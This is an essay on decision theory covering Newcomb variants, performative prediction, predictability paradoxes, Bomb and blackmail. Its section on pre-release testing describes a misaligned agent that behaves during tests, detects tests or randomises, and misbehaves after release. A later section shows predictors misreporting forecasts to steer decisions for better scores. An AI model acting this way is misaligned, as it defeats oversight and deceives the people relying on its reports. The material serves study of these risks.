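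The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this step. He argues that the player's choice is evidence about what is in the box before they learn the connections but not afterwards, so the two situations can have different right answers. Neal responds that an EDT agent in his version of the smoking lesion would pay for a test and then smoke regardless of the result, which he considers irrational. This returns them to the original dispute between EDT and CDT. Self-locating uncertainty can't settle it, because neither side thinks the player might be part of the forecast.

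Neal's advice changes again if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations. He finds that the player may then do best to choose at random. In a simple example that is not Neal's, the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, and the player and each simulation can use a random device whose output the predictor can't foresee. If the player always takes one box, all three simulations do too. The predictor would still fill the box if one of them took both, so a very small chance of two-boxing costs the player almost nothing. The best chance is about one in 6,000, which raises the player's expected winnings by about eight cents. Nozick ruled out such tactics by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty if the player randomises, which Neal considers arbitrary.

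### Beliefs that make causal decision theory agree with the best plan

A CDT agent facing the boxes may wish it had committed beforehand to taking only one. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how often self-locating beliefs can remove this conflict. The "ex ante optimal policy" is the plan an agent would have wanted to commit to before the problem began, if it judged plans as EDT does.

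They consider a predictor who is right 75% of the time. A policy of taking one box has an expected payoff of $750,000, against $251,000 for taking both. One can model this predictor as someone who tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and on tails simulates the player and follows the simulation's choice. The player then needs a credence that they are the simulation, and that credence depends on which side of a well-known dispute is right.

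The dispute concerns Sleeping Beauty, whom experimenters wake once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. "Halfers" think that on waking she should put the chance of heads at 1/2, because she has learned nothing new. "Thirders" think she should put it at 1/3, because only one waking in three follows heads. In Newcomb's problem with the coin, a halfer puts the chance of being simulated at 1/4 and a thirder at 1/3. Both are hundreds of times higher than 1/1001, so either player takes one box.

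The difference matters in other cases. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed that when an agent's choice is connected to other events only through exact copies of itself, the best plan is always compatible with CDT plus a generalised form of thirding. Cooper and colleagues try to extend this to agents who are merely similar. In one example, Dorothea is in a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who must choose twice and forgets the first occasion. Theodora is more indecisive than Dorothea. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability:

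1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Over two occasions, she would run six simulations. On this model, Dorothea should assign a probability of 1/7 to being the original and 6/7 to being one of Theodora's simulations.

Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact model of this kind exists only when the function connecting the two agents' probabilities is a certain type of polynomial. If the function is continuous (has no jumps), they can approximate it with a sequence of such models. If it also has a slope at every point, they can assign self-locating beliefs directly, without imagining any simulations. With an exact model or directly assigned beliefs, the best plan is always one that a CDT agent could settle on, although there may be other plans the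 agent could settle on too. If the function does jump, there are cases in which no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can guarantee that a CDT agent could settle on the best plan.

These results help with predictors who don't run simulations, because Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves as it does. They also distinguish this approach from FDT. An FDT agent sets its own choice and the prediction at once, but a CDT agent with self-locating uncertainty believes that it controls only one of them, without knowing which.

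Carlsmith thinks that whether CDT is right doesn't depend on an agent's uncertainty about being the simulation or the original. Twins wearing different coloured hats know which one they are, and so would twins who want different things, such as a flourishing future and paperclips. If the twins still tend to choose alike, he thinks each should cooperate. He says his confidence in one-boxing comes instead from imagining practice rounds with play money, in which he finds the box full every time he takes only that one and empty every time he takes both. By the time the real money appears, he no longer cares how the predictor does it.

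The case of the hats is a serious difficulty because an agent that can see its blue hat has no evidence that it might be wearing the red one. Cooper and colleagues leave observations out of their main model, so the model doesn't distinguish an exact copy from an agent who sees something different and chooses the same way. The model also evaluates every outcome by one agent's preferences, which assumes the shared concern that the selfish twins lack. The proofs therefore show which beliefs would lead a CDT agent to the best plan, but an agent may have no other reason to hold those beliefs.

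### A button that creates copies

Not knowing who one is can also make a harmless choice look bad. In *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a writer using the name pallas describes a woman at a computer who can press a button. If she does, the computer creates 1,000 simulated copies of her. Each copy faces what appears to be the same choice, but the copies' buttons create nobody. The original gets 1 for pressing and 0.9 for declining, while a copy gets 0.2 for pressing and 0.1 for declining. Each cares only about her own payoff, and since they are identical, they all choose alike.

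Whoever she is, pressing pays her 0.1 more. But if she presses, there are 1,001 people in her position, and only one is the original. Her expected payoff is:

(1 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.2) / 1,001 ≈ 0.2008

If she declines, there are no copies, so she must be the original and gets 0.9. She should therefore expect less than a quarter as much if she presses, even though pressing is the better choice for both the original and the copies.

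An EDT agent declines. A CDT agent can't comfortably do the same, because if it intends to decline, it can be sure it is the original, and then it would get 1 by pressing. If it intends to press, it is probably a copy, but a copy also does better by pressing.

One commenter compares the drop in the presser's expectations to erasing the best evidence of global warming from everyone's mind. People would expect fewer disasters, but just as many would happen. Pressing likewise changes what the woman should believe about herself without making the original any poorer. The commenter makes an exception for anyone who thinks a copy with her memories is as much her continuation as her own body is. Most of her futures would then be poorly paid, so she should decline.

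A variation that pallas adds supports pressing. In it, the computer waits a year before running the copies. A woman who presses should conclude that it is probably next year, but nobody would say that she chose the date by pressing. She controls whether the copies exist only if she is the original, and in that case she gains by pressing. Newcomb's problem is different because the simulation's choice to take one box makes the real player a million dollars richer.

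Another commenter asks what we would say if the copies received a horrible punishment instead of a small reward. Pressing could still be slightly better for each of them than declining, but anyone who pressed should then expect to be one of the thousand being punished. Choosing to press is much harder in that version. Anyone who refuses either cares about the copies, which the puzzle rules out, or thinks the choice affects which of the 1,001 people she is.

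### Testing an agent before releasing it

A tester cares what the agent does, whereas Newcomb's predictor has no stated interest in the player's choice. The tester can simulate an agent, watch how it behaves, and release it only if it behaves well. As in Newcomb's problem, the simulated choice determines what the other party does next. But the tester is the leader here, because it designs the rule linking the simulated choice to its own response, and the agent takes that rule as given and responds to it. Because the agent is uncertain whether it is in a test, the tester can control what the agent does after release.

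Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, model this as a game for an agent that can't remember whether it has been in the same situation before. In their simplest example, the tester runs a test with probability 4/5. If the agent passes, the tester runs a second test with the same probability, but never a third. An agent that misbehaves in a test gets nothing, and the tester doesn't release it. After release, a misaligned agent, whose aims conflict with the tester's, gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving.

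An agent that always misbehaves gets 10 whenever the tester skips the tests, for an average of 2, while one that always behaves gets 1. An agent can do better than either by choosing at random each time. Its best strategy is to behave about 55% of the time, which gives an average of about 2.43.

Tewolde and colleagues identify two effects of testing, which they credit to earlier work by Eric Chen, Alexis Ghersengorin and Sami Petersen. Tests screen out misaligned agents, because an agent with any fixed chance of misbehaving becomes exponentially less likely to pass as the number of tests grows. An agent that misbehaves a tenth of the time has only a 39% chance of passing nine tests, while an agent that prefers to behave always passes. Tests also discipline a misaligned agent that understands the rules, since it has to behave often enough to have a reasonable chance of release.

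A simplified version of the game shows how strong the disciplining effect can be. Let the tester always run *n* tests, and let the agent misbehave with probability *p* each time it chooses, using an independent random draw. It passes every test with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and after release it gets 10*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*, on average. Its expected payoff is therefore:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ × (1 + 9*p*)

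Setting the derivative to zero gives the best chance of misbehaving:

*p* = (9 − *n*) / (9(*n* + 1))

| Tests | Best chance of misbehaving each time | Chance of release followed by misbehaviour | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| 1 | 44.4% | 24.7% | 2.78 |
| 2 | 25.9% | 14.2% | 1.83 |
| 3 | 16.7% | 9.6% | 1.45 |
| 5 | 7.4% | 5.0% | 1.13 |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

With nine or more tests, the agent does best never to misbehave, because it cannot tell whether it is in a test or has been released (self-locating uncertainty). Under a policy of always behaving, an agent facing nine tests will make this choice ten times, nine of them in tests, so there is a one in ten chance that it is now released. Misbehaving once is therefore worth 10 × 1/10 = 1, the same as behaving. With more tests, misbehaving is worth less. The tester needs more tests when the payoff from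 misbehaving is larger. If the payoff were 1,000 instead of 10, the tester would need 999 tests to remove the incentive.

This many tests are necessary only if the agent randomises. A deterministic program, like the twins', must either always behave or always misbehave, so a single certain test is enough to make behaving the better policy.

A CDT agent might also settle on a much worse policy. Suppose there are at least two tests and the agent expects to misbehave every time. Behaving just once would gain it nothing, because the tester would catch it in another test anyway. Always misbehaving is therefore what Tewolde and colleagues call a CDT equilibrium, a strategy the agent can't improve on by deviating once. It yields 0, whereas always behaving yields 1. Self-locating beliefs allow a CDT agent to settle on the best policy, but they don't guarantee that it will. The tester still doesn't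 release this agent, so the tests screen it out even though they fail to make it behave.

The same happens with an agent that cares only about what its present instance receives. It doesn't care about being released later, so it acts as if it had already been released, misbehaves and fails the first test. The tester can make an agent behave only if the agent cares, during a test, about what will happen afterwards, just as the simulation in Newcomb's problem had to care about the real player's money.

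Tewolde and colleagues also allow for several kinds of test and several rounds after release. They suggest that an agent might never misbehave in one kind of situation because it hopes to be released and misbehave in another. A self-driving car might behave well in city traffic so that it could later misbehave on the motorway. Their experiments compare algorithms for finding good strategies in 61 generated problems, and don't measure how often real AI systems misbehave. Algorithms based on "regret matching", which shift towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds, usually found strategies at least as good as standard methods did, often much faster.

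The tester's control over a misaligned agent depends entirely on the agent not knowing whether it is in a test. Tewolde and colleagues point to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in some diesel cars detected emissions tests and changed how the cars ran. In the simplified game, an agent that could detect tests would behave in every one, misbehave after release and collect the full 10, however many tests there were. The tester's control also depends on the agent forgetting the tests it has passed, since an agent that could count nine tests would know that its next choice was real.

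## A predictor that announces its prediction

A predictor can control an agent by telling it the truth, whereas the tester keeps the agent uninformed and Newcomb's predictor hides its forecast in a closed box. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe that several different predictions might each come true if the agent heard it. The predictor can decide what the agent does by choosing which one to announce. But the agent chooses how it would respond to each announcement, so it can arrange its responses to its own advantage.

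### Two acts and two announcements

Suppose a waiter knows a regular customer so well that he can work out what she would order after anything he might say. Before she orders either soup (A) or salad (B), he announces which she will choose. Her response function lists what she orders after each announcement. With two dishes and two announcements, there are four possible functions. An announcement is consistent, or a fixed point of the function, if she orders the predicted dish after hearing it.

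| Response function | Order after hearing "A" | Order after hearing "B" | Consistent announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | "A" |
| Always B | B | B | "B" |
| Conform | A | B | "A" and "B" |
| Oppose | B | A | None |

Suppose a waiter predicts what a diner will order and tells her his prediction. If she always orders soup, "soup" is the only accurate announcement, and hearing it doesn't change her order. If she always orders what he announces, any dish he names will be an accurate prediction, so he can choose her order. If she always orders something other than what he announces, every announcement is wrong. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build a different route. They conclude that a predictor facing an agent that acts against announced predictions either isn't accurate or doesn't share its prediction.

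The waiter can therefore choose between accurate announcements only with the conformer, and he needs a reason other than accuracy to pick one. The philosopher Jenann Ismael describes an extreme case in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019). Someone asks an oracle what answer it is about to display. Any answer it gives is true, so it can pick the one whose consequences it prefers. Ismael thinks making a decision is similar, because people can't be wrong about what they are deciding as they decide it. A conformer lets the waiter's announcement determine what she does, as her own decision normally would.

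Opposing the waiter's prediction protects the customer only if he is honest. A waiter who doesn't mind being wrong can get her to order soup by predicting salad. To be safe from both kinds of waiter, she must order the same dish whatever he says, but then she can't use anything helpful he tells her. The table leaves out what she does when he says nothing. An honest waiter has to stay silent with an opposer, because she would make any prediction he announced false, and she then orders whatever she would have ordered unprompted.

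If the customer decides in advance how she will respond to a prediction, and the waiter chooses his words to suit those responses, she is the leader. But people often haven't thought about this, and an agent's maker may have selected its responses. The responses matter more when the announcement comes with a prize or a threat, as in the transparent Newcomb and Bomb decision problems.

### Forecasts about a crowd

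Economists met this problem on a larger scale. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast influences the events it is about. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of later work, calls this influence "performativity" and describes two replies from 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani considered price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing one (an underdog effect).

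Let *p* be the forecast share of people who will do something, and let *f*(*p*) be the share who do it after hearing the forecast. A forecast is consistent if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Both papers used a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer to show that a consistent forecast exists if the quantities are bounded and *f* is continuous, meaning it has no jumps.

For a single share, the proof is short. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. The difference *f*(*p*) − *p* is therefore at least zero when *p* = 0 and at most zero when *p* = 1. If *f* has no jumps, the difference must equal zero for some forecast *p*.

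Even if a crowd reacts against forecasts, some forecast will be consistent as long as the crowd reacts gradually. Suppose the share of drivers who use a bridge is always 1 minus the forecast share, because people avoid expected traffic. If the forecast is 80%, only 20% use it, but a forecast of 50% comes true. A single opposer could also react gradually, by choosing at random. If told there was a 50% chance she would order soup, she could toss a coin to decide, which would make the forecast correct. The opposer in the table has no consistent announcement because she switches abruptly from one dish to the other.

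A bank run is the conforming case. Suppose each customer withdraws their money if the forecast share of withdrawals is above a personal threshold. Most thresholds are near one half, and the share of customers whose threshold is below *p* is:

*f*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

Setting this equal to *p* and rearranging gives *p*(2*p* − 1)(*p* − 1) = 0, so the consistent forecasts are 0, 1/2 and 1.

| Forecast withdrawals | Actual withdrawals |
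|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 15.6% |
| 45% | 42.5% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 57.5% |
| 75% | 84.4% |
| 100% | 100% |

A forecaster who knows this function can save the bank by predicting no withdrawals or ruin it by predicting that everyone will withdraw, and will be right either way. The forecast of 50% is unstable. If the forecaster announces 45% and then keeps replacing the forecast with the latest result, it falls to 42.5%, 38.9% and 33.6%, and continues towards zero. If the first forecast is 55%, it rises towards 100%.

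*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) divides people into four types that match the four response functions, except that they respond to what they expect others to do. Some always cooperate and some always defect. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even when a correct private one does not. In the bank example, a forecaster who stays silent may be unable to tell what customers will come to expect of one another, but a forecaster they believe can set those expectations by announcing a prediction.

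Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs to know the whole function, including how far people believe the forecast. The bank shows how much this matters. Suppose only a share *b* of customers believe the forecast, and the rest leave their money in. Actual withdrawals are then *b* × (3*p*² − 2*p*³). A forecast of zero is still consistent, but any other consistent forecast must satisfy:

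*b* × (3*p* − 2*p*²) = 1

The expression in brackets is never more than 9/8, so this has a solution only if *b* is at least 8/9. If fewer than eight customers in nine believe the forecaster, the only forecast that can come true is that nobody will withdraw. If 95% believe the forecaster, the forecasts that can come true are 0%, about 56% and about 94%.

Jordan showed in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. By contrast, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) claims that accurate prediction is always efficiently possible, however forecasts influence events. Its standard of accuracy is a form of calibration, which requires forecasts to be right on average over many cases, so the result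 doesn't give the waiter a true announcement to make to a single opposer.

The 2025 paper also proves that a forecaster can meet this standard while having the highest possible expected error on the outcomes its forecasts produce. The bank's 50% forecast is an example. As an estimate of each customer's probability of withdrawing, it is right on average, but its expected squared error is 1/4, the highest of any announcement, while the forecasts of 0% and 100% have no error.

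### Agents that do the opposite

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what follows from the case of an agent that does the opposite of what is predicted. In 1965 Michael Scriven described an agent that wants to defy prediction and has the same information and abilities as the predictor, so it can work out the prediction without hearing it. He argued that this information must lead to either a false prediction or no prediction, and concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable.

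Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that Scriven confuses what the information implies with what someone inside the world can deduce from it. In their version, a predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a set time, and the agent reads the slip and later chooses the other number. The prediction *P* is correct only if it equals the act *A*, but the agent makes *A* = not-*P*, so a correct prediction would require *P* = not-*P*. No amount of knowledge or computing power makes that possible. Some of Scriven's critics had thought the outcome depended on which party calculated faster, but speed doesn't matter here because the prediction is due at a set time, before the agent chooses.

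The agent's choice is still determined. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the agent will choose 1. But the predictor can't correctly predict 1 in writing, because the agent would then choose 0. An observer outside the universe could predict both what the predictor writes and what the agent chooses, because the agent couldn't react to the observer's forecast.

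Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting constraints. In a deterministic universe, the laws and the initial state determine both what the predictor writes and what the agent does. Requiring the two to match adds a third condition, and nothing guarantees that the laws and initial state satisfy it. Astronomers can predict Jupiter's position because their calculations have almost no effect on its orbit, whereas a prediction that the agent reads directly affects what the agent does.

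Rummens and Cuypers go further and say that such conditions generally have no solution, so the conformer is an exception. But three of the four response functions have a consistent announcement. With three dishes on the menu, only eight of the 27 response functions lack one, and the proportion lacking one approaches about 37% as the menu grows. These counts treat all response functions as equally common, which real ones are not, but they show that an announced prediction isn't usually impossible to get right.

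The count also bears on Alvin Goldman's 1968 suggestion that a deterministic universe could contain a "book of life", a complete and correct account of a person's life that the person reads without making any of it false. Rummens and Cuypers accept that this is possible but consider it a quirk, because every entry must still be true after the person reads it. Suppose the book covers 20 choices between two acts, and the reader's response function for each choice depends only on that entry and is equally likely to be any of the four. The chance that a correct book could exist is then (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%. It would be much higher for a reader with settled habits who paid little attention to the book, and 100% for one who never opposed it.

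Ismael's opposer is a box with a red light and a green light that flashes whichever colour the prediction does not name. If the universe is deterministic, a predictor with enough information should apparently be able to forecast what the box will do. Ismael answers that determinism doesn't imply that anything inside the universe could have enough information. In Newton's physics, even a very long list of past events doesn't fix the next one unless the list is complete, because one more object could change the forces. In relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so a solar flare could affect the box two minutes from now even though no sign of it has reached Earth yet.

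Garrett and Joaquin (2021) reply in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability* that the puzzle doesn't require anyone to deny that a perfect predictor is possible. It is simply incoherent for someone to predict correctly that a friend will have eggs for breakfast if the friend, on hearing the prediction, will choose not to. The same puzzle arises without determinism, for example if the predictor receives its information from the future instead of calculating it.

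In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst agrees that the situation is logically impossible but still wants an explanation, much as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true. He finds it mysterious that a device the predictor will meet later could stop it from knowing the laws and the past now. His solution, which Ismael had defended in 2016 and later dropped, is that laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens. The laws then depend partly on the future, so a predictor that has yet to meet such a device can't know them.

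Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, removes much of the mystery by distinguishing between knowing which light will flash and announcing it. The predictor can hold the correct forecast in its memory, as long as it doesn't reveal it. Ismael's second explanation supports this. She says that even a predictor with complete information would fail, because its prediction is one of the causes of the flash. This seems a better explanation than ignorance of distant events, since a box that swaps two colours depends on very little besides the prediction it receives.

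The box reliably defeats announced predictions because its wiring is deterministic, so a failed announcement is not evidence against determinism. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the puzzle has no implications for determinism or for the predictability of deterministic systems. That is right about prediction from outside the universe, but a predictor inside it is limited in what it can truthfully reveal.

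Defying a prediction doesn't prove that an agent is free, since a simple machine can do it. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over the predictions they hear. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) treats defiance as a policy that a person can adopt and carry out. Unlike the machine, a person can adopt a different policy when they have reasons to. A person therefore has guidance control whether they go along with a prediction or defy it, as long as they do so for good reasons.

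### Forecasts that influence a decision

A predictor may steer events even if it cares only about its score. Forecasting often uses a "proper scoring rule", which gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting their true beliefs, provided that the report doesn't affect the outcome. A commenter on the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that when the report does affect the outcome, the predictor can gain by being more accurate or by making the outcome easier to predict, and these can conflict.

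Suppose a team's chance of finishing a project on time is 0.1 + 0.8*p*, where *p* is the announced forecast. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 50%, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the predictor announces 0%, the true chance falls to 10%, so the forecast is wrong, but its expected squared error is only 0.1. Announcing 100% gives the same error. A predictor that minimizes expected squared error will therefore either discourage the team by announcing 0% or encourage it by announcing 100%, with no reason to prefer one over the other.

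*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a more serious case. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The unit is an opposer, though its aim is to help patients. If the forecast is 70% or lower, 90% of these patients die, and if it is higher, 20% die, so no forecast is consistent with the death rate it leads to.

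Standard training would make the predictor's forecasts swing back and forth across the threshold. If it did learn to get the best score, it would announce exactly 70%, the highest figure that doesn't trigger extra care. Its expected squared error would then be 0.13, compared with about 0.42 for an announcement of 71%, but mortality would be at its highest because patients wouldn't get the extra care.

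The unit could instead ask for two conditional forecasts, one for patients who receive extra care and one for those who don't. This removes the circularity, because a patient's chance of dying with extra care doesn't depend on whether the unit decides to give it. The honest forecasts are that 20% would die with extra care and 90% without it, so the unit would choose extra care. But the predictor gets a better score on patients who don't receive extra care, because 90% is closer to certainty than 20%. It therefore scores better by claiming that more than 90% would die with extra care. The unit then withholds the care and never finds out that the claim was false.

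Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If the decision-maker always takes the act with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can guarantee that they take the act they would prefer if they knew the true chances. In an example that Hudson repeats, one act has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. The predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. An honest predictor expects a score of −0.69, because the decision-maker takes the first act. It can raise this to −0.56 by claiming that the first act has only a 20% chance, which leads the decision-maker to take the second.

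Hudson's remedy uses at least two predictors and scores each by how far it beats the average of the others. A more predictable act then raises all their raw scores equally, so none gains an advantage. For each act, the decision-maker considers only the predictors' most favourable forecast, then takes the act that looks best.

Suppose in the example that one of two predictors claims 20% for the first act and the other honestly says 50%. The decision-maker still takes the first act, and the liar expects to lose to its rival by about 0.22. If both claim 20%, the decision-maker takes the second act and the predictors tie. But either predictor could then switch to 50%, which would get the first act chosen, and expect to win by 0.22. Hudson proves that the decision-maker gets their preferred act in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. Among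 symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve that result, so Hudson warns that honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

Other remedies are more demanding for the decision-maker. One requires the decision-maker to choose every act with some probability, including terrible ones. Another lets the predictor choose the act and pays it according to how good the result is, so the decision-maker must put a value on every outcome. Hudson's method avoids both requirements, but it doesn't guarantee honest forecasts for the acts the decision-maker rejects.

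Hudson tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight acts and eight outcomes. Predictors trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about the chosen act but less accurate overall, because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable acts. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Under zero-sum training, accuracy and results continued to improve, and the same training reduced manipulation in predictors that had already learned it. The main proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Hudson relaxed this assumption slightly in the experiments by drawing two different predictions from one model, which removed manipulation faster than training on two identical predictions.

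## A prediction that has already gone against the agent

In Newcomb's problem, the forecast stays hidden until the player has chosen. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version, which they credit to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The player sees whether the million is there, and so knows the forecast, before choosing. If the million is missing, the forecast has gone against the player, and it is hard to see how any choice could still affect it.

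A player may respond differently to a full box and an empty one, so the problem must specify which response the predictor forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares's predictor fills the box if it expects the player to take only that box after seeing the million inside. Suppose its forecasts are right 99% of the time. The player has four possible policies, each specifying whether to take one box or both when the box is full and when it is empty.

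| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

A player who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million finds the million 99% of the time. In the other 1%, the box is empty, and taking both boxes then adds $10 to the average payoff. A player who would take both boxes on seeing the million sees it only when the predictor makes a mistake. The best policy is therefore to leave the $1,000 when the million is there and take both boxes when it isn't. The player can't plan to take the $1,000 as well and still expect to find the million, because the predictor forecasts that choice.

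A CDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An EDT agent takes one box when the box is opaque, but takes both here because its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents once it can see the money. Both agents average $11,000. An FDT agent uses what it sees to identify which of its responses it is choosing, but doesn't hold the contents of the box fixed. It reasons that if it took both boxes on seeing the million, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. It therefore leaves the $1,000 and averages $990,010.

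Before the prediction is made, an EDT agent expects $990,000 if the box is opaque and $11,000 if it is transparent, so it would pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing inside. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming because they think a rational agent should never expect to lose by learning something.

They also compare the problem to one from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy finds someone dying in the desert, and offers a lift only if the passenger will pay her $1,000 in the city. Once there, the passenger has nothing more to gain by paying. Many people think the passenger should pay, although they would take both transparent boxes. The two problems have the same structure, so Yudkowsky and Soares put little trust in people's differing intuitions about them. But a causal decision theorist can say that paying seems right because not paying would betray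 someone who saved the passenger's life.

In another version, the predictor fills the box if it expects the player to take only that box on seeing it *empty*. The best policy is then to take both boxes if the million is there and only the empty box if it isn't, which averages $990,990. A player who follows this policy and finds the box empty gets nothing, though they could have taken $1,000. But players who would take the $1,000 in that situation average at most $11,000.

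### A bomb in the open box

MacAskill's example Bomb, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, has a similar structure, but the agent stands to lose its life. It faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but may contain a bomb, which would burn the agent slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to see which box it would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and nothing there otherwise. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left.

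The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict its actions again. It therefore has no reputation to protect, and no later predictor will reward it for sticking to a policy. Let *D* be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as dying this way. The expected costs are then:

| | Before the prediction | After reading the note |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | *D* / 10²⁴ | *D* |
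| Take Right | $100 | $100 |

Before the prediction, taking Left is the better policy unless *D* is more than $10²⁶. If the agent valued avoiding this death at a trillion dollars, the policy would cost it a trillionth of a dollar on average. After reading the note, CDT and EDT agents take Right and lose $100, while an FDT agent takes Left and burns to death.

MacAskill thinks this breaks Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he thinks any decision theory should respect. It says that an agent who is certain what each act will bring should take the act with the best result. He anticipates the objection that nobody should be completely certain about the world, and answers that a principle about near certainty would work just as well.

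Real people could rarely trust a predictor this much. If *D* is $10 million, Left is the better policy only if someone who would take Left despite the bomb has less than a one in 100,000 chance of finding one there. A commenter on the critique says that anyone who reads the note is more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor, and should take Right.

Another commenter points out that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation sees. This makes a large difference to the expected cost of each policy:

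| On seeing a bomb | On seeing no bomb | Cost if the simulation sees no bomb | Cost if the simulation sees a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | *D* / 10²⁴ | *D* / 10²⁴ |
| Right | Left | Almost nothing | About $100 |
| Left | Right | Almost *D* | About $100 + *D* / 10²⁴ |
| Right | Right | $100 | $100 |

If the simulation sees no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it isn't. A bomb then means the predictor has made a mistake, and an FDT agent can avoid it like anyone else. The theories disagree only if the simulation also sees a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory*, a forum post from July 2026, rewrites the example so that the predictor explicitly forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. It also replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up, which makes more sense because the last person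 in the universe has no use for money.

A CDT agent takes Left if the note predicts Left and Right if the note predicts Right. It is a conformer, like the customer who orders whatever the waiter announces, so the predictor can choose what to show the simulation and thereby decide whether the agent pays $100. She can't do this to an FDT agent, which takes Left either way. Refusing to conform saves the FDT agent $100 in almost every case, but it dies in the remaining one.

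If the simulation sees the bomb, anyone reading the note might be the simulation. The commenter who raised the ambiguity thinks a selfish person should then take Right, because the choice makes no difference to the simulation, but taking Left could kill the real person. A CDT agent that cares about the real person could settle on either box. If it expects to take Right, the real person will also see a bomb, so the agent has a substantial chance of being the real person, and taking Left is too dangerous. If it expects to take Left, the real person will almost never see a bomb, so the agent is almost certainly the simulation. Taking Right would then make the predictor put a bomb in the box that the real person is going to take.

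### Blackmail aimed at people who pay

The predictor in Bomb gains nothing from the agent's choice, but a blackmailer gains from people who pay, so she has a reason to find out who they are. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer with information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts the victim will pay.

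A CDT or EDT agent that receives the threat pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she can safely threaten it. An FDT agent would refuse, and if her predictions are perfect it never receives a threat. Suppose instead that she threatens everyone who would pay and, by mistake, a fraction *e* of those who would refuse. The expected losses are:

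| | Before any threat | After the threat arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | *e* × $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

If *e* is 0.09%, a refuser loses $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses. It refuses even after receiving the threat, when it knows that the blackmailer has misjudged it and that refusing will cost $1,000,000. If *e* is 0.11%, a refuser loses $1,100 on average, so the FDT agent pays. It therefore refuses blackmail only from people who are good enough at telling who will pay.

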